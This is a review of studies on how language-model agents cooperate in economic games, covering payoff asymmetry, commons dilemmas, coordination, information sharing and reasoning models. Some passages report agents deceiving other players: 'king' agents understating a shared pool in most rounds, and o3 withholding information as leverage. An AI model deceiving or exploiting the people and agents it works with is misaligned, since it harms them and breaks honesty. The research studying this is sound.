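### Doubling one player's payoffs

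Suppose an experimenter doubles the row player's payoffs in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game and leaves the column player's unchanged. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 10, 0 | 2, 1 |

The unequal payoffs don't change the incentives of players who care only about their own points. Each still earns more by defecting in any single round, whatever the other does. The minimum chance of another round that makes the grim trigger worthwhile is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5 for the row player and (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 for the column player.

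For players with Fehr–Schmidt preferences, the game does change, because mutual cooperation now leaves row three points ahead. If row expects column to cooperate, cooperating is worth 6 − 3β and defecting is worth 10 − 10β, where β is guilt. Row should therefore cooperate only if

β ≥ 4/7 ≈ 0.57,

compared with 0.4 in the equal game. If column expects row to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 − 3α and defecting is worth 5 − 5β, where α is envy. Column should cooperate only if

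β ≥ 0.4 + 0.6α.

Doubling both players' payoffs would have left the threshold at 0.4 for each of them.

The previous section's estimates for Gemma-7B were a guilt of 0.542 and an envy of 0.454. Two players with these values could sustain cooperation in the equal game if each expected the other to cooperate. In the unequal game, neither would cooperate, because row would need a guilt of 0.571 and column 0.672. However, Gemma's acceptance of very low offers fits an envy of at most 0.125. With an envy of 0.125, column would need a guilt of only 0.475, so it would cooperate if row did. Row would still defect because its guilt would be about 0.03 too low, and column would then do better to defect as well.

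Unequal payoffs also make the cooperation rate a poorer guide to concern for others. Mutual cooperation produces 9 points in total, but the total rises to 10 if row defects while column cooperates. A row player who wanted the highest total and didn't mind inequality would therefore defect. Abels and colleagues found roughly those preferences in three models' one-off choices.

#### Adding a fixed disadvantage

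Demir and colleagues give an example in which the inequality comes from adding a constant to one player's payoffs instead of multiplying them. Two prisoners each serve one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the cooperator serves three years. One prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to that prisoner's sentence in every outcome.

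The extra years don't change what either prisoner gains by defecting, but the prisoner with the conviction is now worse off than the other in every outcome. Guilt applies only to a player who is ahead, so it can never give that prisoner a reason to cooperate. Envy gives that prisoner a reason to defect, since defecting against a cooperator narrows the gap from five years to two. The better-off prisoner's threshold for cooperating with a cooperator is a guilt of one third, with or without the extra five years.

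Demir and colleagues argue that comparing raw payoffs is a mistake in such games, because it treats a difference in circumstances as a difference in behaviour. They propose placing each player's result on a scale from that player's worst payoff to their best, which makes both unequal games symmetric. In the doubled game, for example, each player's payoffs become 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the guilt needed to cooperate returns to 0.4. They designed this correction for agents that learn a game from scratch by reinforcement learning, which began cooperating sooner with it. A language model might compare raw points or relative ones, and its predicted choices in the same game depend on which it compares.

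#### Evidence from the prisoner's dilemma

In the experiments that Demir and colleagues review, people generally cooperate less when payoffs are unequal. In several of these, disadvantaged players defected more often, while Lopez and colleagues found that players with high rewards were particularly unlikely to cooperate. Both results are compatible with the calculation above, in which inequality raises the threshold for both players.

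There is little direct evidence on language models. All four of Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas gave the two players identical payoffs. So did the games in the studies by Pal and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, who changed both players' payoffs together. The closest experiments with recent models use other games.

### Two producers with different valuations

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents running on Gemini Pro in two games from economics. One was a Cournot game, in which each producer chooses a quantity and a larger total makes every unit less profitable. An agent that chose quantity x earned

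x(b − X),

where b is the agent's valuation (what a unit is worth to it before costs) and X is the total quantity.

If two agents both have a valuation of 15 and each plays its selfish best reply, each chooses a quantity of 5 and earns 25. If both reduce their quantity to 3.75, each earns 28.1. If only one then goes back to 5, it earns 31.3 and the other earns 23.4. The choice between these two quantities is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

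In one equal game that Yao and colleagues describe, both agents started with a quantity of 5. One cut its quantity in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75. When the researchers made an opponent overproduce, the agent retaliated in the same round, then went back to 3.75 once the opponent cut its output. Near the end, the agents returned to selfish best replies.

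This cooperation depended on the prompt. Agents told to maximize only their current-round profit played the Nash equilibrium. In the other game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, the cooperative prompt included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone and advice to punish an opponent who exploited this.

#### The switch to selfish play

Yao and colleagues then widened the gap between the two agents' valuations. While the gap was small, the agents still behaved alike, and at least one of them held back from its selfish best reply. When the gap was large, both essentially played their selfish best replies. The change was sudden, but Yao and colleagues don't report the gap at which it happened.

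They attribute the switch to the agents' reliance on equal treatment. The agents could not see each other's valuations, and in their written reasoning they assumed that the other's valuation matched their own. Matching the other's quantity costs an agent more profit as the gap between their valuations widens, and beyond some point the agents stop trying to match.

Self-interest could produce the same switch. Suppose the first agent's valuation stays at 15 and the second's falls by d. If both choose the same quantity, the first agent can earn at most 28.1. If both play selfish best replies, it earns (5 + d/3)², which is more than 28.1 once d exceeds about 0.9. So a gap in valuations of more than about 6% makes equal quantities worse for the first agent than no cooperation. A far-sighted agent with no concern for the other could therefore agree to equal quantities when the gap is smaller than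 this and refuse when it is larger.

Both agents could still gain from another kind of cooperation. With valuations of 15 and 12, selfish agents produce 6 and 3 units and earn profits of 36 and 9. If each cut its quantity by a fifth, they would earn 37.4 and 11.5. But they would have to settle on unequal quantities without knowing each other's valuations. Maximizing total profit would be even harder to agree on, because the first agent would produce 7.5 units and the second would produce and earn nothing.

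### Unequal power over a shared resource

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) kept the payoff formula the same for everyone and varied only the players' power. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent earned a third of what it took from the pool plus a quarter of what the group left in it. Each dollar an agent took therefore earned it a net 8 cents or so and cost each of the others 25 cents. The remainder then doubled, up to a limit of $120, so the group could take $60 per round indefinitely. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed and the game ended.

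In the equal version, all four agents chose at once and could take up to $30 each. Borah took the first two unequal versions from an experiment on people by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, and added the third:

- A **boss** chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same $30 limit.
- A **king** also chose last and could take everything that remained.
- A **king with false reports** had the same power and also announced the size of the pool to the others, truthfully or not.

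The table shows the average number of rounds the pool survived for six of the eleven models. The number in brackets is an equality index, which is 1 when all four agents earn the same.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King with false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 (1.00) | 12.0 (0.99) | 12.0 (0.96) | 8.0 (0.87) |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 (1.00) | 12.0 (0.94) | 3.8 (0.95) | 2.8 (0.88) |
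| o3 | 12.0 (1.00) | 8.4 (0.96) | 7.2 (0.97) | 8.6 (0.95) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 (1.00) | 7.8 (0.97) | 2.0 (0.86) | 1.2 (0.60) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.0 (1.00) | 4.4 (0.93) | 1.0 (0.65) | 1.2 (0.55) |
| o4-mini | 8.8 (0.98) | 4.8 (0.93) | 1.2 (0.93) | 1.2 (0.89) |

Across these six models, equality fell by an average of 4.1% with a boss and 20.5% with a king who could make false reports. For the ordinary king, Borah's text gives a fall of 10.2%, but the figures for the individual models average 11%. Across all eleven models, the falls were 4.3% with the boss, 14.6% with the ordinary king and 28.6% with the king who could make false reports. With false reports, equality fell by 75% for Grok 4.1 and 60% for Gemma 3 27B, but by only 4% for o3.

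A small fall in this index can reflect a sizeable advantage for one player. GPT-5's boss took about $30 per round while each worker took about $9. The pool survived because the total stayed just below $60, but the boss earned about 37% more than each worker, which lowered the index by only 6%.

The index also doesn't measure losses that all players share. With a king, o4-mini's agents still had an equality score of 0.93, but the pool lasted barely one round and the group's total earnings fell from $611 to $54.

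#### Greed or short-sightedness

A king who empties the pool in the first round also does badly, so the collapses may not be driven by greed, even though they look like it. If the three others take $12 each, $84 remains. A king who takes it all earns $28 and ends the game. If the king takes $24 per round instead, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. A king who does this for 11 rounds and takes everything in the twelfth earns $281.

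GPT-4o's king came fairly close to this plan. It typically took about $15 per round until the eleventh and about $75 in the last, explaining that sustainability no longer mattered. Its restraint therefore doesn't show much concern for the other agents. In the first round, GPT-4o Mini's king took 96% of what remained.

Borah separately asked the six models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan with higher total earnings. Each model chose the sustainable plan at least 92% of the time. Several models could therefore recognize the better plan when asked directly but still failed to follow it as king. This failure harmed the other agents, but it is weak evidence of how much weight the king gave to their payoffs.

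The kings exploited their control of information by misstating the size of the pool in 94% of rounds, usually understating it so that the others would take less. False reports significantly reduced equality but had no statistically detectable effect on how long the pool survived.

The word "king" might have prompted models to act out a familiar character. Borah tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini by replacing the titles with neutral labels such as "Agent D", and the results hardly changed. But each model had only five runs in each version, so its averages are imprecise. For example, GPT-4o's average of eight rounds with false reports has a margin of error of almost five rounds.

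### Taking turns in the battle of the sexes

Suppose the players in a battle of the sexes earn 10 and 7 points if both choose the first option, 7 and 10 if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Alternating between the two options gives each player an average of 8.5 points per round. If they can't agree on a pattern, they can instead play the equilibrium in which each picks their own preferred option with a probability of 10/17, but they then match only 48% of the time and average 4.1 points each.

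Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, released in 2023, failed to take turns when paired with a simple program that alternated between the options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, so the two matched only every other round. With payoffs of 10 and 7, this would earn GPT-4 50 points over ten rounds, while following the alternation would earn it 85. Insisting on one's favourite can work against a partner who eventually gives in, but this program never adjusted, so GPT-4 lowered its own score by insisting.

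GPT-4 could recognize its partner's pattern of alternating but failed to use it when choosing its own moves. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round. When it observed the same game between two other players, it did so from the third round. Asking GPT-4 for a prediction before each choice partly fixed the failure, and it began alternating in the sixth round.

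The same researchers also had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play one another in 1,224 games. The models scored lower in games like the battle of the sexes than in games like the prisoner's dilemma. But the score was a player's points as a share of what it would have earned by getting its highest payoff in every round, so even perfect turn-taking with payoffs of 10 and 7 scores only 85%.

#### Results from 2025

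Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, tested four later models with these payoffs in February 2025. Each model played ten-round games against itself in five languages, with personas that described each player as cooperative or selfish. Coordination improved over the rounds for all four models, but they ended far apart:

| Model | Coordination by the last round |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly perfect |
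| GPT-4o | Moderate |
| Mistral Large | Somewhat more mismatches than matches |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Largely uncoordinated |

The study's list of models gives GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o, so the version is uncertain. Selfish personas sharply reduced coordination and earnings, as one would expect if both players insisted on the option they preferred and got nothing.

Two players can match their choices every round without taking turns at the higher payoff. If both always choose the first option, one earns 10 points every round and the other earns 7. Their combined score is 17 points per round, the same as if they took turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's near-perfect coordination could therefore reflect either a fair arrangement or one player always giving way.

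In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (July 2025), the same team, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick and let players exchange a message before each choice. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch in the first round to moderate coordination in the last, but with them it improved only slightly. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them, although in Vietnamese its total earnings were as high or higher with messages.

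The players almost always failed to match, which is worse than random choice would produce, so either both usually insisted on their own option or both usually gave way. Messages could help only if they led one player to insist and the other to give way, and two copies of the same model may well make the same proposal or the same concession. This explanation is speculative, and the wide confidence intervals leave the size of the effect uncertain.

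#### Newer models

Affonso's 2026 study included two versions of the battle of the sexes, but its coordination rates of 62% to 85% combine them with four other games. One of those is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so a high rate doesn't mean both players succeeded. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still bases its account of the battle of the sexes on GPT-4's failure to alternate. That result is a poor guide to current models, since GPT-4 began to alternate when prompted to think about its partner's next move.

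## When do models reach the outcome that is best for everyone?

Groups of models can fail to reach good outcomes even when each agent has little to gain by not cooperating, because some agents withhold help they could give at no loss to themselves, or treat the others as unlikely to do their part.

### Helping when it costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight models, mostly from 2025, in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information out of 100. Every agent started with different pieces and always had two tasks open. A public directory listed who held what, and an agent that sent a piece kept a copy. The prompt told all agents to cooperate and maximize the system's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting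 everything it needed, answering every request and submitting finished tasks immediately.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to test whether agents were unwilling to cooperate or incapable of it. When requests were automated, agents didn't have to ask for information, so a low score suggests they didn't share it. When replies were automated, every request received a truthful answer, so a low score suggests they failed to ask or to submit their work. The table shows output as a percentage of the program's 204 tasks.

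| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for it. OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 Mini were good at asking but did not share readily, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models withheld information.

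The evidence that models deliberately withhold information is strong only for o3. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". GPT-5 Mini wrote about this in 8% of its notes and answered only 45% of requests. But o3-mini did so in 0.1% of its notes, and it answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when requests became automatic. A steady unwillingness to share can't explain that drop. o3-mini also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, so the volume of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

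#### Bonuses and explicit instructions

Paying agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task's value for each piece they shared nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Another remedy was instructing agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as possible. This raised GPT-5 Mini's output from 79 tasks to 157 and DeepSeek-R1's by 78%. Neither remedy changed the output of Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than 6%.

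GPT-5 Mini gained more from the protocol (99%) than from the bonus (75%), even though Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling. They present the bonus as a remedy for unwillingness and the protocol as a remedy for incompetence, but the protocol also told agents to share, so it could have addressed either problem.

The study's data don't show that more capable models cooperate less, although its title suggests they do. The correlation between general ability and output was 0.16, and with only eight models, the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative.

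### Trusting the others in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, the main obstacle to the best outcome for everyone is doubt about what the others will do. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used a four-player version in which each player earned 10 points if all four hunted the stag. A player who hunted a hare earned 3 points whatever the others did, and a player who hunted the stag without the full group earned nothing.

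Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the chance that all three others will join is at least 30%. If they decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to join, because 0.67³ ≈ 0.30. A player who thinks each of the others will probably join may therefore still do better by hunting a hare.

The players were four older open models: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. In groups with one of each, the cooperation rate was 0%. It rose to 96.7% when each player could broadcast a single word before choosing. In groups of two pairs from the same model families, it rose from 52% to 100%. Players soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds.

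These messages were not binding, but players had no reason to lie, because a hare hunter earns 3 points whatever the others believe. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a defector earns 5 points instead of 1 if the other player believes a false promise to cooperate, so self-interested players should ignore such promises.

Messages were less reliable in a public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. When the experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average earnings from 184 tokens to 128. Higher contributions alone would have raised earnings, so the loss must have come from more punishment. When the experimenter multiplied the pot by 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and earnings from 458 tokens to 480. But self-interest was no obstacle to contributing in that case, because with four players a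 multiplier of 4 returns every token in full to its giver.

#### False and missing messages

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had one of the four players always announce "stag" and then hunt a hare, so the group could never succeed. The other players chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, but only 43% of the time in the second, after they had seen the lie.

Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched permanently to hunting hares, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying for the stag. The models that switched earned 2.42 points per round, and those that kept trying earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues describe these as two stable types of model, but GPT-4o's behavior varied with the number of players. It counted as a permanent switcher in all 27 four-player games in which it wasn't the liar, but in only 10 of 27 games with five or six players.

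Honest groups also failed when players knew that they were missing some of the messages. When all messages were visible, all four players hunted the stag in 70% of rounds. This fell to 5% when the researchers showed each player only its two neighbours' messages and said so in the prompt. When they hid the same messages without telling the players, the rate was 100%. El Mir and colleagues conclude that knowing information was missing caused the drop, rather than the missing information itself.

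The comparison is flawed because the prompts that didn't mention hidden messages also left out the number of players. Leaving out the number probably helped by itself, since success was 100% under these prompts even when players could see every message. A player that isn't told the size of the group may treat the messages it sees as complete.

In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), a program secretly reversed some players' choices to study the effect of unintended errors. The other players saw the reversed choices, which also counted towards the result. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, and the seven models tested included GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. In groups of five that needed three players to hunt stag, success fell from 97% with one reversed player to 12% with four.

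The reversals themselves directly cause most of this fall. If all five players choose the stag and the program reverses four of the choices, only one stag hunter remains. With four reversed players, the groups would still have succeeded 78% of the time if their original choices had counted. The models thus became somewhat more cautious after seeing false reports, but their behaviour changed much less than the results did. Liu and colleagues had no five-player groups without reversals, so the size of the full effect is unknown.

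### Reaching a shared target

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a game in which a group must pay to avoid a possible catastrophe. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, all players lose their remaining units with probability p.

If everyone contributes an equal share of 20 units, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 40(1 − p). The group should therefore contribute nothing when the risk is below 50% and reach the target when it is above 50%. Even at high risk, a player who expects the others to contribute nothing should do the same, because one player's 40 units can't reach the target. As in a stag hunt, contributing makes sense only if a player has some confidence that the others will too.

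Huynh and colleagues ran games with six copies of each model at eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%. Neither Qwen3 235B nor Grok 4.20 reasoned before answering. If the group made the best choice at every risk level, players would keep 25.5 units on average.

| Model | Contribution per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average units kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
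| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The success rate alone is misleading because it doesn't show how much players overpaid or how closely they missed the target. Gemini and Grok both always reached the target, but Grok's players kept paying long after the pool was full and gave away most of their money. Qwen's groups almost always fell just short of it, because players usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth.

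#### Contributions that ignore the risk

Huynh and colleagues use "cooperation without adaptation" to mean that models contribute about the same amount whatever the risk. All the models except Grok gave roughly the equal share at every risk level above zero. Human groups in the original experiment, by contrast, reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

Four of the five models contributed even when the risk of catastrophe was zero. Neither caution nor concern for others can explain this, because there was no catastrophe to prevent and the pool pays nothing back, so the contributions helped nobody. At a low but nonzero risk, a player who greatly fears losing everything might reasonably pay 20 units.

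The prompt may partly explain this. In it, the pool was a "climate account", the group "must" reach the target, and the players' own goal was never stated. Replacing the loaded wording changed little. When Huynh and colleagues also told the players that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk but still contributed about 20 units at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to the size of the risk, contributing 8 units at 10% and 20 at 90%.

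Models sometimes fail to adapt even when they understand the game. When asked separately which strategy paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. But the players who answered these questions contributed nearly the same amounts at low and high risk.

#### Mixed groups

A group's success also depended on which models were in it. All-Gemini groups never failed, but replacing one of the six Gemini players with Qwen cut their success to 11 games out of 30. The five Gemini players contributed 100 units in total and Qwen usually contributed 18, which left the pool 2 units short of the target. When the group could reach the target only if every player gave an equal share in the last round, Qwen gave nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini.

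Groups of Claude or Grok players could still succeed with a Qwen player among them because Claude and Grok tended to contribute more than their share. One Grok player also enabled five Qwen players to succeed in most games. Overpaying wastes money when everyone does it, but it protects a mixed group against one unreliable member. It can also lead others to contribute less. GPT-5.6 Luna gave an average of 10.5 units instead of 20 when it played with five Grok players.

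Within any group, a player who contributes less keeps more, because all players share the same pool and risk. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents copy higher earners. When the population was a single group, copying favoured Qwen, the model that tended to contribute least. At 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. When a population of 30 agents formed random groups, copying favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%.

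### Changing the rules of a dilemma

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, asked how to get cooperation when self-interest favours defection. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played every possible pairing or grouping in four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0;
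- a three-player public goods game;
- a trust game in which both players choose at once;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. If not, the lower player earns the lower number plus 2 and the higher player earns the lower number minus 2, so each player wants to undercut the other.

In games played only once, the recent models defected nearly every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it defected about 80% of the time. It sometimes identified defecting as the better move but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

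The prompts told every model to maximize its own points. Pal and colleagues found that an instruction like this can end cooperation in some models, and Cobben and colleagues found much more cooperation when models advised people in realistic stories. The finding from these prompts therefore shows how the models play when given selfish goals, the case the mechanisms below are meant to handle.

#### How a contract changes the incentives

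A contract lets players agree in advance on payments that depend on their moves. Suppose two players in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game agree that anyone who cooperates collects 3 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one defects, the defector's payoff falls from 5 to 2 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 3. The player's own payoff comes first in the table.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
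|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 3 points whatever the other player does, while defecting earns 2 or 1, so even a player who cares only about points should cooperate. Any payment above 2 points has this effect, because it brings the payoff for exploiting a cooperator below 3. Players should also accept the contract, since without it both would defect and earn 1 point each.

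#### Mediators, repetition and reputation

A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players can see. A good plan in this game is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting, which is 1 point if the other player defects and 5 if they cooperate. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it removes the danger of being exploited.

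Repetition lets players retaliate against a defector. In the games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, above the 50% needed for the grim trigger strategy to sustain cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma. Players could see the last three rounds.

With reputation, players meet new partners in each round but can see each partner's recent moves. Defecting lowers a player's later payoffs if future partners respond by defecting. But a player who defects to punish a cheat looks like a cheat too. Tewolde and colleagues therefore also tested a fuller record that included the moves of a partner's earlier partners, which lets players tell punishment from exploitation.

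They proved that every mechanism can make cooperation an equilibrium, though repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of further rounds. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, for example if all players reject the contract, so theory alone can't predict how well a mechanism will work.

#### Which mechanisms worked

For contracts and mediation, each model proposed a design, and the players then voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the gap between universal defection (0%) and universal cooperation (100%) the models closed on average.

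| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's moves only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

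Contracts outperformed mediation mostly because of the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma the two were about equal, and in the trust game repetition did best. In an additional stag hunt, where mutual cooperation earned each player 5 points, the order of the mechanisms was nearly reversed. Players averaged 3.7 points without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.8 with repetition and 4.9 to 5.0 with reputation. Contracts may be an unnecessary complication when players only need reassurance that others will cooperate. GPT-4o and Qwen did particularly badly with contracts in this game.

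Reputation worked poorly in the dilemmas because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. The fuller record made cooperation rarer, though it should have helped. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, even though players then have less reason to protect their reputations.

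Some players can do worse even when the average score rises. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player earns when everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts, though its average has a margin of error of about 0.6 points.

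The experiment also tested the mechanisms under ideal conditions, with accurate records, mediators that always followed their published plans, and automatic contractual payments. Outside an experiment, someone would have to provide these conditions for the agents. Tewolde and colleagues add that cooperation among agents can harm outsiders, as when companies collude.

#### Selection for higher earnings

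Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. Without a mechanism, this selection drove out the more cooperative models, and the share of the gap closed fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the share rose to 99 or 100%. These mechanisms make cooperation with other cooperators profitable, so models that cooperated reliably displaced those that didn't. The game studied by Huynh and colleagues had no such mechanism to penalize low contributors, and selection within a single group favoured them.

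The simulation selected only among the six models' existing strategies, so it can't show whether these mechanisms would withstand a model trained to exploit them.

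## Do reasoning models cooperate less?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In game theory, thinking through the payoffs favours defection in a prisoner's dilemma played once but can favour cooperation in a repeated game, so the predicted effect of reasoning on cooperation depends on the game.

Studies from 2025 found that reasoning models cooperated much less than other models, in both single and repeated games. Newer results are more mixed. For example, when Tewolde and colleagues told recent models to maximize their own points in single games, the models defected nearly every time, with or without reasoning.

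### Ten models in six games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models with and without reasoning from five developers. For OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, they compared two separate models from each. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 30B, they switched reasoning on or off in the same model. Each model made 100 choices in each game.

Three of the six games measured cooperation. In the dictator game, the model divided 100 points with a partner who had none. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other, who would receive double. In the public goods game, each of four players could keep 100 points or put them all in a pot, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally. The prompts set no goal and described future interaction as uncertain. Each cell in the table shows the model's result without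 reasoning, then with it.

| Models | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50%, 10% | 100%, 0% | 64%, 0% |

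Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning reduced Qwen's cooperation rate to zero but lowered Claude's by only 4 points. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected even without reasoning, so its rate had little room to fall.

The dictator game results are the most informative about social preferences. In the other two games, a model might defect because reasoning led it to expect others to defect. A dictator's payoff doesn't depend on what others choose, yet all five reasoning versions gave less.

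#### Adding reasoning to GPT-4o

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% with no steps to 33% with fifteen, and most of the drop occurred within the first five or six. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer cut its cooperation rate by more than half.

The model was the same throughout, so differences in training can't explain these drops. But the steps may have introduced a goal that wasn't in the prompt. In one five-step example, GPT-4o's last step was to account for uncertainty and maximize self-interest. A similar instruction ended GPT-4o's first-round cooperation in the study by Pal and colleagues.

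Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models generous by default, while reasoning techniques, some of which came from work on poker, favour outdoing an opponent. They compare this to a 2012 experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more, though later experiments on people had mixed results. The language model data don't test the explanation about poker.

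#### Punishment

The other three games measured willingness to give up points to punish someone. In the ultimatum game, the model stated the smallest offer it would accept. In second-party punishment, the model had given a partner 50 points and received nothing back, and it could give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In third-party punishment, it could give up 6 points to punish a player who had taken points from somebody else.

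All five reasoning versions punished their own partner less often than their non-reasoning versions did. Qwen's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 57%. Results in the other two games were mixed. OpenAI's o1 punished the third party in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with reasoning did so every time, slightly more often than their non-reasoning versions. In the ultimatum game, DeepSeek-R1 demanded an average of 22 points out of 100, while DeepSeek-V3 demanded 10.

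Li and Shirado's summary that reasoning models consistently enforce norms less is therefore too strong. Self-interest can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 demands more, since a responder only loses points by refusing an offer.

#### Groups of GPT-4o and o1

In another experiment, GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, some of them mixed. Groups with only GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, groups with only o1 players earned 740, and each additional o1 player lowered the group's earnings. These totals appear to exclude the 100 points that each player received every round, since a group that never contributed would have kept 4,000 points. With those points included, the all-GPT-4o groups finished with about 7,900 points and the all-o1 groups with about 4,700. That is about 40% less, a smaller gap than in the published totals.

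In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than GPT-4o players in the early rounds because they contributed less often but still received a share of the pot. GPT-4o players then cut their contributions, while o1 players slightly increased theirs. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate fell from 57.5% at the start to below 50%.

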